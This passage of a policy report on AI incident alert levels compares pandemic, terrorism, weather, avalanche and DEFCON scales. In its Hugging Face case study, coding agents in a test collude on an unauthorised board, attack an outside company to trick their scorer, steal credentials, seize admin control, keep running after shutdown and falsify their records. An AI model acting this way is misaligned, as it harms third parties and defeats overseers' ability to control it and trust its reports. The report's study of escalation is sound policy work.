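WHO replaced the 2009 guidance in 2013. The new version separated national actions from the global phases and asked governments to base their measures on their own risk assessments, according to Pandemic Information News' *WHO pandemic influenza risk management* (2013). WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* describes four phases. The interpandemic phase is the time between pandemics, and the alert phase begins when officials identify a new influenza subtype in humans. The pandemic phase and a transition phase follow.

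The global phases no longer have measures attached, so they describe an emergency but no longer work as an escalation ladder. A single WHO declaration is now less likely to commit many governments to spending money on a mild disease. But governments have also lost a shared signal to act, and one that has not set its own triggers may wait too long.

### The yes-or-no emergency declaration

The emergency that Chan declared on 25 April 2009 belonged to a separate system from the pandemic phases. The International Health Regulations, which bind WHO and its member states, define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. This category covers more than influenza and has no phases, so an event either qualifies or does not.

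The Director-General decides, but must first hear from the affected countries and an emergency committee of experts, and consider the scientific evidence and the risks to health, travel and trade. The committee only advises. In 2009 it could not call its own meetings, and Mackenzie told the reviewers that it "did not exist outside meetings", so the initiative lay with the Director-General.

Declaring an emergency allows WHO's Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless she renews them. This is a useful de-escalation rule because keeping a recommendation in place requires a new decision. But WHO cannot punish countries that ignore its advice. In 2009 several countries banned pork from Mexico, the United States and Canada, although international organisations had assured them that pork did not spread the virus.

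The reviewers thought WHO had set a rather high threshold for declaring an international emergency. They believed that cholera in Haiti and polio in central Asia, both in 2010, might have qualified, and suspected that WHO held back because the process took so much staff time and money. WHO could only declare an emergency or not, so it also had no formal way to indicate that an outbreak was serious but not yet an international emergency.

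Critics later said WHO had declared emergencies too late for Ebola in West Africa and for COVID-19, and some proposed an intermediate level so that WHO could warn countries earlier. Governments have since amended the regulations to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This may help mobilise resources for the worst outbreaks, but it does little for early warning, because an event must first qualify as an ordinary international emergency.

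### Costly measures and a single trigger

The virus's spread was a reasonable trigger for the first steps in 2009. Laboratories could confirm within days that the virus had reached a new country, while its severity remained unclear for months. If the virus had turned out to be deadly, governments that waited for good evidence of severity before ordering vaccine would have received the doses too late.

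But the value of a vaccine depends on severity as well as spread. Suppose a virus infects 10 million people in a country. If it kills one in 10,000 of them, 1,000 people die, and if it kills one in 100, 100,000 die. Both outbreaks would count as phase 6, and a contract tied to that phase would commit the government to the same purchase in either case.

Monitoring an outbreak more closely and shipping stockpiled drugs cost little if the outbreak turns out to be mild, so spread alone can justify them. Larger commitments could also begin on evidence of spread if officials can scale them back as they learn more. For example, a vaccine contract might reserve factory capacity at phase 6 but leave part of the order open until trials show how many doses each person needs.

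## Should an AI tier track severity, spread or strength of evidence?

WHO's phases tracked spread because laboratories could measure it quickly. An AI alert system could track spread, severity or strength of evidence, and each might indicate a different tier on the same day.

Severity is how much harm an incident has done or could do. The people harmed often notice first, as when a company discovers that someone has copied its files. Harm takes time to appear and to measure, so a tier based on confirmed harm rises late. Counting potential harm allows earlier action, but someone has to estimate it.

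Spread is the number of systems, organisations or countries that an incident has reached. Each victim sees its own part, and a developer can follow its own agents through its logs, but nobody automatically sees the whole incident. Spread also doesn't measure harm, since a software update that made a chatbot slightly too wordy could reach a hundred countries in a day.

Strength of evidence is how firmly the evidence shows that the incident is real and that an AI system caused it. The developer usually has the best evidence, because it can read records of the model's actions and written reasoning. But a developer can have excellent evidence of a trivial fault, and evidence about a serious one may take too long to gather. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether training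 caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Eight questions and three outcomes

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) combines severity, spread and strength of evidence in a sequence of eight questions meant to identify incidents that need international coordination.

| Step | Question | What it mainly measures |
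|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident are the assessors? | Strength of evidence |
| 2 | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military use? | Scope |
| 3 | Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? | Potential severity |
| 4 | Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? | Spread |
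| 5 | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (Level 4 or 5 of five)? | Severity |
| 6 | Does containing the incident require several countries? | Spread |
| 7 | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | Severity and spread |
| 8 | Did a near-miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | Potential severity and spread |

There are three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. An incident escalates immediately if the answer at step 3 is yes. It also escalates if it causes harm at Level 4 or above and crosses borders. Near-misses and less harmful cross-border incidents lead to an alert.

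Step 3 does not require confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues justify this exception for incidents that leave little time to intervene, are likely to cause severe and irreversible harm, and cannot be followed from start to finish by any single organisation. For example, a developer might see a model help someone design a weapon but have no way of knowing whether that person built it. The step is based on WHO's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox.

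Step 4 groups related incidents so that many small harms can count as one large one. Incidents belong together if they share a technical fault, a model capability or a context. Step 7 measures irreversibility by whether responders can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. After fake sexual images spread on a platform, the platform might manage the first three and still be unable to undo the harm to the people shown.

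The researchers tried the framework on ten incidents. It escalated five: a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, a flood of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign and an effort to plant propaganda in AI training data. It produced alerts for two: an exposed database and an agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. It discarded three: an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, military targeting systems, and a company's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

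The ricin case shows a drawback of asking about causation first. Help with a chemical or biological weapon would escalate at step 3, but assessors reach that step only if they accept at step 1 that AI was a cause, which they may not know early in an investigation. The framework records levels of confidence at step 1, and a case with low confidence could still proceed when the possible harm is very great.

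The results for deepfakes and psychological harm are also less certain than they look. Gomez and colleagues write that both escalated on severity once step 4 had grouped the cases, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm. Each scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add these up. On a strict reading of its rules, both should have produced alerts rather than escalations.

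The same team designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results, with no independent list of correct answers to check against. The exercise is therefore more useful for finding gaps in the rules than for estimating how often the framework would be right.

### Why existing rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues found four design patterns that lead to under-detection, one of which is waiting for confirmed harm. They say California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts a leak of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires harm for nearly all of its serious incidents. The only trigger they found that works without confirmed harm is SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls.

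Developers see most hazards first but have the least institutional incentive to report them. Gomez and Machado add, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, that intelligence agencies and journalists found some influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

Some schemes also assess each incident separately. At its peak, the Grok image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and a rule that scores one image at a time would miss most of the harm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

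Some thresholds are also impractical. The AI Act covers infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights, but a developer can hardly work out during an emergency which laws those are and whether an incident has broken one. SB 53 sets clear but very high thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. DORA's thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in two or more EU countries, and losses above €100,000. A bank can check these fairly quickly, and an incident can qualify long before it becomes a disaster.

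The last pattern is treating a continuing condition as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This harm has no clear beginning or end and always crosses borders, so a trigger based on spread would either always be on or never switch on. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in their own framework. They suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

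A tolerance would detect a sudden change, but it could make a high level of harm seem normal. If the baseline were 500,000 affected people, the alert would stay off as long as the number did not rise. Someone other than the developers should therefore set the baseline, which would require shared definitions and much more data than outsiders now have.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, grade loss of control by severity and persistence. Persistence is how hard it is to stop an AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has started. They distinguish three degrees:

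- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do so, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

This use of "strict" is much narrower than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also covers cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. The researchers want to keep officials from "crying wolf" over incidents that fall short of loss of control.

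Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. This is an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses.

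But the same assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI system that disabled power stations and caused $500 million in losses would be a national event by the government's standard but only a deviation by Apollo's. The researchers say their boundaries are not exact, and the designers of an alert system would need to revise this one before using it.

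Persistence is a useful addition, since an incident that people can't stop deserves a stronger response than one that has ended. But it adds no information to the researchers' graph, because they use the same economic estimate for both axes. Two incidents with the same low estimated cost would look identical on the graph, even if someone ended one in five minutes and nobody could stop the other.

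### The Hugging Face intrusion on four dates

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym with some safeguards switched off. ExploitGym tests whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and some of its 898 tasks appeared to be impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

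*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

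Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They also obtained passwords and access keys and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared connected to the test, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

A simple scale shows how ratings for severity, spread and evidence would have differed. Suppose severity is low if the operator can repair the damage without lasting loss, medium if private data or credentials are stolen from a working service, and high if people die or the damage is national. Spread is low for one organisation, medium for two to ten, and high for more. Evidence is low for an unexplained anomaly, medium if records point to an AI agent, and high if investigators can trace the activity to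 a particular developer's model.

| Date | Severity | Spread | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Low | Low | Low for the intrusion; high for earlier misbehaviour inside OpenAI |
| 16 July | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 20 July | Medium | Medium | High for the two companies; medium for the public |
| 26 August | Medium | Medium | High |

On 13 July the public knew nothing and Hugging Face was only just discovering the intrusion, but OpenAI had already had several warnings. In late May an internal team had seen unauthorised internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an internal outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the affected service. OpenAI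 fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The leaders handling that outage did not understand the significance of the message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company had strong evidence of what looked like a minor internal problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. A scale based on potential severity might have raised the tier on 5 July, because agents that could take over an internal service might also attack an external one. Under the Gomez framework, the outage could have counted as a near-miss or even a loss of developer control.

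Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first described the intrusion publicly on 16 July. Intruders had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company was still checking whether customers were affected. More than 17,000 recorded events suggested that an autonomous agent was involved, but Hugging Face did not know which model powered it. The company reported the intrusion to the police. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

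The evidence improved quickly after a security alert at OpenAI on 19 July. By 20 July OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen, and the same account on another company's service had appeared in both investigations. But Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still report only that an AI agent was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the public learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July, five days after the first disclosure.

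The emergency continued during those five days. Hugging Face had contained the attack on its own systems, but on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A government relying on public reports would have seen a contained intrusion at one company while agents were still breaking into another.

By 26 August, when the full reports appeared, the known spread was somewhat wider because OpenAI (2026) had disclosed that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. Severity had hardly changed, and the evidence was the strongest it had been. Yet OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, so a tier based on evidence alone would still have been at its highest level a month after the main danger had passed.

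Even then, the evidence was stronger for the agents' behaviour, which has independent support, than for the damage. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but there was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how far the intruders had got into either company's systems, so the account of the damage rests mostly on what the two companies have said.

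The grade for spread also depends on what is counted. Counting organisations gives a medium grade, but counting agents would have given a high one from 11 July. The number of organisations is more useful for deciding whom to warn, while the number of agents is more useful for deciding whether human responders can keep up.

The incident was a "deviation" on Apollo's scale, since no known estimate of its cost comes near $1.4 billion. It was harder to stop than that label suggests. The agents had a new message board within days of OpenAI's first repairs. OpenAI later reported that the whole model family had been shut down, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

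### Does it matter whether the agents "went rogue"?

Many news reports used that phrase, including *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected. Common Dreams quotes her as saying that "rogue" and "loss of human control" encourage groupthink, because people confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function in a system doing a task "it was directed and given access to do". She also said few people understand the limits of the isolated environments in which companies test models.

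Her objection matters for an alert system because officials who think a machine has turned against its makers may choose drastic measures when the company needs to repair its test and isolate it properly. The word "rogue" can also shift attention away from the company that ran the test. An engineer at Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Khlaaf made her comment more than a month before the later findings appeared, and they support only part of her argument. The agents were trying to get a high score on a test that OpenAI had set, and Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But OpenAI had not given them access to Hugging Face, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task but took part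 anyway. Agents also experimented with falsifying their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications.

Responders may need to contain an incident before they can settle its cause. Stolen credentials are as useful to an agent with a badly designed reward as to one with hostile aims. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria for this reason. Assessors can rarely determine intent at the start and do not need to know it to decide whether to escalate. WHO's rules likewise apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute similarly said that an AI can cause harm without anyone misusing it.

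Who caused an incident, and whether they meant to, can still influence politicians. Schneier on Security suggests that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, although the damage, spread and evidence could have been identical. Deciding in advance which facts determine the tier would make it somewhat harder for officials to treat the same event differently depending on who caused it.

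The cause matters more once the immediate danger is over. A company can repair a faulty test in days, but if training has taught a model to break into other systems, the model may do so again in a different test. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The decision to restart the model should therefore depend on the cause, even if the decision to stop it does not. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to describe the lower tiers by what a system did, for example "agents accessed another organisation's systems without permission", and to leave out words like "rogue".

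### Combining the dimensions

A single score for severity, spread and strength of evidence is the easiest to announce, but it can rank a trivial fault above a possible catastrophe. Suppose responders grade each dimension from 1 to 3 and add the results. A trivial but well-documented fault in thousands of systems scores 1 for severity, 3 for spread and 3 for evidence, a total of 7. An early warning of a possible catastrophe in one laboratory scores 3 for severity, 1 for spread and 1 for evidence, a total of 5. Different weights would change the totals, but people still could not tell from the total what kind of danger they faced. IST's warning levels have some of this problem because their criteria mix all three dimensions.

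Another rule takes the highest grade on any dimension. The possible catastrophe, which scores 3 for severity, would reach the top tier, but so would the trivial fault. Responders could apply the rule only to severity and spread, but a harmless fault that reached many countries would still set off the strongest measures, as a mild pandemic did in 2009. The rule also fails when moderate harm falls into several categories, as in the deepfake case, because the highest of several 3s is still 3.

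A grid keeps the dimensions separate. The illustrative grid below puts potential severity in the rows and strength of evidence in the columns.

| Potential severity | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Record the event | Investigate | Repair in the normal way |
| Medium | Preserve records and watch more closely | Pause the activity and limit network access | Keep it stopped until investigators can explain it |
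| High | Pause the activity while checking | Stop the model and warn others who may be at risk | Stop related models and begin a joint response |

Spread then determines who must act. An incident inside one company may need only that company, while one that reaches other organisations requires warning them and perhaps getting help from cloud providers or governments. A grid is harder to remember than a single number, and people can still disagree about potential severity. But it makes clear what they disagree about. It also lets responders take reversible measures that cause little disruption on weak evidence, while reserving more disruptive ones for stronger evidence.

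If OpenAI had graded the events of 5 July as medium in potential severity with strong evidence, under this grid the tests would have stayed stopped until someone could explain the agents' behaviour. The tests resumed two days later. But that grade is easier to assign in hindsight, and a busy response team might have chosen "low". That is a good reason to add a few automatic triggers like those of Gomez and colleagues, defined specifically enough that an agent taking administrator control of an internal service counts as a loss of developer control.

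## How many tiers should there be, and how should they be worded?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government wanted a simple way to tell the country how likely another attack was. In March 2002 it introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, a five-colour scale that lasted until 2011. Police and fire departments wrote plans around it, but the public mostly ignored it.

### Five colours, mostly yellow

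The scale ran from green (low) through blue (guarded), yellow (elevated) and orange (high) to red (severe). The colours were supposed to reflect both how likely an attack was and how serious it could be, according to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*. Yellow meant a "significant" risk and orange a "high" one, which gave ordinary readers little idea of the difference.

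The national level started at yellow. Officials raised it to orange five times, the last in December 2003, for 10 to 30 days each time. The orange periods totaled 93 days in about nine years, so the level was yellow roughly 97% of the time. Officials never lowered it to green or blue, as FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted when the government ordered a review. They used red once, for three days in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain.

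In practice the national scale had two levels. An official who declared the risk low would have been blamed for the next attack, while leaving the level at yellow ("elevated") had no downside for that official. But when the level stays at "elevated" for years, people can no longer tell from it that the risk is higher than usual.

The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force reported in 2009 that the system worked reasonably well for governments, emergency services and companies, especially once officials began targeting alerts at particular places and industries. In 2004, for example, officials raised the level only for financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. Among the public, the task force found indifference at best and a "disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst.

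Even people who followed the subject closely weren't sure what the alert level was. When the task force presented its findings, one council member thought New York and Washington had been at orange since 2001. The chairman replied that he thought most of the country was still at yellow, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009).

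The task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours. If the colours stayed, it wanted three levels instead of five, with "guarded" as the normal state. It also wanted each alert to explain the threat and tell people what to do. Because officials found it easier to raise the level than to lower it, the task force wanted alerts to end automatically within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping them.

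### Two levels that nobody used

In 2011, the National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the US colour-coded threat levels with two named ones. An "elevated" alert would warn of a credible threat without a known time or place, and an "imminent" alert would warn of a specific threat expected very soon. Every alert would carry an expiry date and, where possible, advice on what to do, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Public Guide* (2011).

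This ended the permanent yellow level, but officials then issued no alerts at all. In a Stanford thesis on the two systems, Grossman (2015) described the new one as silent since its inception. The department explained in its *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* that no threat had met the standard for an alert. The designers had removed too many of the lower levels, so the department restored one by adding the bulletin, a third kind of notice for general trends that fell short of that standard.

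Expiry dates caused a different problem. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the last public bulletin had expired five months earlier, and the department did not issue another. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) reported that, according to a notice on the alert website, the site had not been updated since 17 February because of a lapse in funding. Visitors could not tell whether officials thought the threat was low or had stopped maintaining the page. An alert system with expiry dates should also show when someone last reviewed the situation.

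The department did warn police forces privately, and ABC News reported the warning's contents within two days, according to Newsmax's *Cities Heighten Security Protocols Amid Internal DHS Alert* (2026). Separate alerts for professionals and the public still make sense, because the two groups have different things to do. But officials should expect the professional alert to leak and have a public version ready.

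### Avalanches and volcanoes

Avalanche forecasters have had more success with five levels, numbered 1 to 5: low, moderate, considerable, high and extreme. In a Colorado survey reported by The Colorado Sun (2026), 92% of backcountry travellers said avalanche conditions had influenced their plans, and 76% said they had chosen terrain with lower danger. These figures are self-reported, and people who answer a survey about avalanche forecasts probably pay more attention to them than most skiers do. Still, skiers can act on a forecast by picking a gentler slope or staying at home, whereas the public had no similar way to respond to yellow.

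Many people don't read avalanche danger levels quite as forecasters intend. The danger is supposed to grow faster than the numbers. One Swiss estimate has it doubling at each step, which would make level 5 sixteen times as dangerous as level 1. In an online survey with 3,195 responses, 65% of participants thought the North American scale rose in equal steps. Most said they avoided the backcountry at levels 4 and 5 however they understood the numbers, so the mistake matters more at levels 2 and 3, when many people still go out.

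For those skiers, levels 4 and 5 lead to the same decision. The distinction may still help officials decide whether to close a road or evacuate a village.

Level 3 has the opposite problem, because it covers days that differ widely in risk. The ski blogger davidof (2026) writes that a level 3 day can be 6 to 12 times as risky as a level 1 day, depending on the snowpack, and that the Swiss now divide level 3 with plus and minus signs. Forecasters may use a middle level often simply because middling conditions are common, so heavy use does not prove that they are timid. Timidity is a more likely explanation with terrorism alerts, because officials had few events to check the level against.

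The European Avalanche Warning Services have spent six years revising their scale. They have kept its five levels and are replacing technical terms with plainer descriptions (*Join in*).

Volcanologists at the US Geological Survey use two scales, one for people on the ground and one for pilots. The ground levels are normal, advisory, watch and warning, and the aviation levels are green, yellow, orange and red. The two usually rise together, but the ground level can be higher when lava threatens a village without producing enough ash to endanger aircraft.

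### What people understand by "watch", "warning" and "advisory"

The US National Weather Service uses three of the same words in a different order. A weather watch means a serious hazard is possible, and a warning means one is imminent or already happening. An advisory covers a less serious hazard, so it ranks below a watch in severity, but it ranks above a watch in certainty. Many people confuse the three. One participant in a National Weather Service focus group said they might once have known the difference but had forgotten.

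The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification* (2018) describes seven surveys on winter weather, thunderstorms, tornadoes and floods, for which a contractor collected 7,492 responses in February and March 2018. The winter surveys asked people to choose the correct definition of a term from three options. About 70% chose correctly for "winter storm watch" and 43% for "winter storm warning". For the winter advisory, only 14.5% did so in mild regions and 17.4% in cold ones. Random guessing would have produced about 33%, so most people seem to have had a definite but wrong idea of what "advisory" meant.

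The surveys also tested four new sets of terms. Each participant imagined a hazard developing over several days and read a series of messages using either the current terms or one of the new sets, chosen at random. After each message, participants said what they would do, from nothing to taking protective action, and how likely they were to monitor the forecast, prepare and act. Analysts made 204 comparisons between each new set and the current terms. The table shows how often participants responded significantly more or less protectively to the new terms.

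| New terms, from mildest to most serious | More protective | Less protective |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook, Warning, Warning, Warning | 7.8% | 26.5% |
| Notice, Alert, Warning, Emergency | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| Possible Event, Moderate Warning, Severe Warning, Extreme Warning | 10.8% | 22.1% |
| Possible Conditions, Level Orange, Level Red Warning, Level Purple Warning | 20.6% | 7.8% |

The colours and the new nouns did best, but about 70% of the comparisons showed no significant difference. The set that repeated "Warning" did worst, although its messages still described the changing weather. People evidently responded to the headline as well as the details.

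The results also varied by level. "Level Red" beat the current "Warning" in 39% of comparisons and never lost to it. "Possible Conditions" never beat "Watch" and lost to it in 23%. "Moderate Warning" lost to "Advisory" in a third of comparisons, perhaps because people took "moderate" to mean they didn't need to do much.

Participants only said what they would do in imaginary storms, and the analysis counted a more protective response as a better one. A frightening word for a minor hazard would therefore score well, but it would cause trouble in practice because an alert system also needs people to do less when the danger is small.

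*Hazard Simplification Project* (Williams, 2018) reports a companion study on heat and wind in which colours again did best, by a modest margin. Participants thought a "Wind Advisory" less risky than a "High Wind Watch". Williams treats this as a misunderstanding, but it is partly reasonable, because an advisory does signal a milder hazard. The confusion comes from putting severity and certainty on one scale.

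The National Weather Service decided to drop "advisory" and describe minor hazards in plain language instead, for example "Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM". Two main terms would remain. The agency's *Hazard Simplification Proposal* links one to "prepare", for a possible significant event, and the other to "take action", for one that is imminent or occurring.

Carrying this out has been slow. The agency first said the change would come no earlier than 2024, then that it had set no date and would not start before 2025. One reason for caution is that other organisations have built the old terms into their procedures. In an earlier survey with nearly 4,500 responses, organisations needed at least three months on average to adopt new terms, not counting the time to teach them to the public.

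Meanwhile the National Weather Service has been adding distinctions at the top of its scale. In June 2026 it announced that forecasters would be able to mark some blizzard and ice storm warnings as a "Particularly Dangerous Situation" from about 1 October (*Service Change Notice 26-52*, 2026). As with the terrorism bulletins, officials who had settled on a small number of levels found that they needed another.

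### When a tier is worth having

More tiers let people match their response more closely to the danger, but they also create more boundaries to argue over. Suppose two competent assessors score AI incidents from 0 to 100 and always differ by 10 points. If their scores were equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, they would choose different tiers about 22% of the time with three equal tiers, and about 56% with six.

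A disagreement over which tier applies matters less with six tiers, because the steps between them are smaller. With only two or three, moving up a tier may trigger so many costly measures that officials delay it, as they did before declaring phase 6 of the 2009 influenza pandemic. The right number therefore depends on how many distinct responses people can carry out. If two neighbouring tiers lead to the same response, the boundary between them only causes arguments.

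Officials can also make an alert more precise without adding tiers by limiting where it applies. The 2004 financial alert covered only three areas, and an AI alert could cover only one family of models or one cloud provider's customers. That would be more useful than an industry-wide level, which could easily stay at a middle tier for years.

Numbers are a poor way to name tiers, as Corpus Christi's Level 1 showed, because they can run in either direction. DEFCON 1 is the highest alert, while avalanche level 1 is the lowest. A short instruction, such as a single verb, avoids this confusion, but different people need to do different things and may ignore an order that comes without a reason. The evidence for using instructions is also indirect, because none of the four sets of terms in the 2018 weather surveys used them as labels.

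### Rewording the six-colour AI scale

Most of the labels on IST's AI scale are adjectives. Three of its color and label pairs match the old terrorism scale: green for low, orange for high and red for severe. Yellow is "medium", which is very close to the "moderate" that did badly in the weather surveys. An engineer can't tell from the labels what should change when the level rises from high to severe.

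Sorting the levels by what an operator should do would leave five. White and green could merge into "work normally", since neither involves an incident in real-world use. Yellow could become "check", orange "limit" and red "stop". Black deserves its own tier because the operator's controls have failed by then, and someone outside the company has to cut off computing power or network access. Most of the public would need only two messages, one to prepare for a disruption and one to act.

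As an illustration, here is how the orange level might read as an instruction:

> **LIMIT: agents running on Model X, until 18:00 UTC on 14 March.**
>
> Operators: block the agents' access to outside networks, cancel their stored passwords and keep all logs. Confirm to the incident office by 20:00 today that you have done this.
>
> Customers: start no new agent tasks, and change any password you have given to an agent.
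>
> Reason: agents at two companies have used passwords that nobody gave them.
>
> The advice to customers ends at the time above unless the incident office renews it. Operators must keep the network limits in place until the developer shows that it has fixed the cause.

The last paragraph departs from the task force's rule that alerts should end automatically. Letting a warning lapse is fairly safe because officials can issue another, but Gruetzemacher's objection to lifting containment too early applies to the network limits.

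Nobody knows yet whether engineers would follow this wording better than "Level 3, orange, high". A developer could test this using the weather service's method, randomly giving each staff member one version or the other during an exercise and counting how many take the right steps. Developers should ideally do this soon, before companies and governments write the existing labels into their procedures.

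## Can raising an alert level make a crisis worse?

A rival army may react to a warning, unlike an avalanche or a storm. DEFCON, the readiness scale of the US armed forces, sets out what troops should do, and opponents who notice the troops' actions interpret them for themselves.

### Five levels of readiness

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, approved the scale in August 1959 and put it into effect on 1 November. Until then each command had its own readiness levels, which could have caused great confusion in an emergency, according to a declassified history by NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. During exercises, commands used code names for the levels, presumably so nobody would mistake a drill for a real order.

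| Level | Exercise name | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Normal, with a closer intelligence watch |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Increased |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | Increased further, one step short of a posture for general war |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum, for imminent war |

When the level changes, each command carries out the plans it has written for the new level. Commanders may add steps of their own, within limits. The White House and the Joint Chiefs can order a change for all forces, one service or one region, and commanders have sometimes raised the level for individual units, so different commands can be at different levels on the same day. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* counts at least a dozen limited alerts since 1959 but only four worldwide ones, in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001.

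Even military personnel have been unsure what alert levels mean. In January 1991, the captain of the battleship USS *Wisconsin* announced over the loudspeaker that the ship was at DEFCON 2. A reporter on board saw one officer look up the term in a spy novel.

### Three Cold War alerts

On the night of 15 May 1960, US Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates was in Paris for a summit with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. An American U-2 spy plane had come down in the Soviet Union two weeks earlier, and Gates already knew that Khrushchev planned to set conditions the next morning that would wreck the talks. At about midnight, Gates asked for a "quiet increase in command readiness", without public notice if possible. He mainly wanted to check communications, because he, the President and the Secretary of State were all abroad.

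The result was DEFCON 3, which the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) identifies as the first use of the DEFCON system. Gates still called it a communications test in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto* (1960). He said that no forces had moved, but conceded that some commands had gone further than he expected and that the order had led to public speculation. He had wanted only one of the many measures that DEFCON 3 included. Burr and Kimball's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (2022) records no Soviet response.

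The second alert came after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October 1962 and put US forces at DEFCON 3, according to Defense Media Network. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October, as a memorandum in Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020) confirms. The alert was meant to deter the Soviet Union and prepare US forces in case the blockade failed. SAC spread its bombers over more airfields and kept some nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock.

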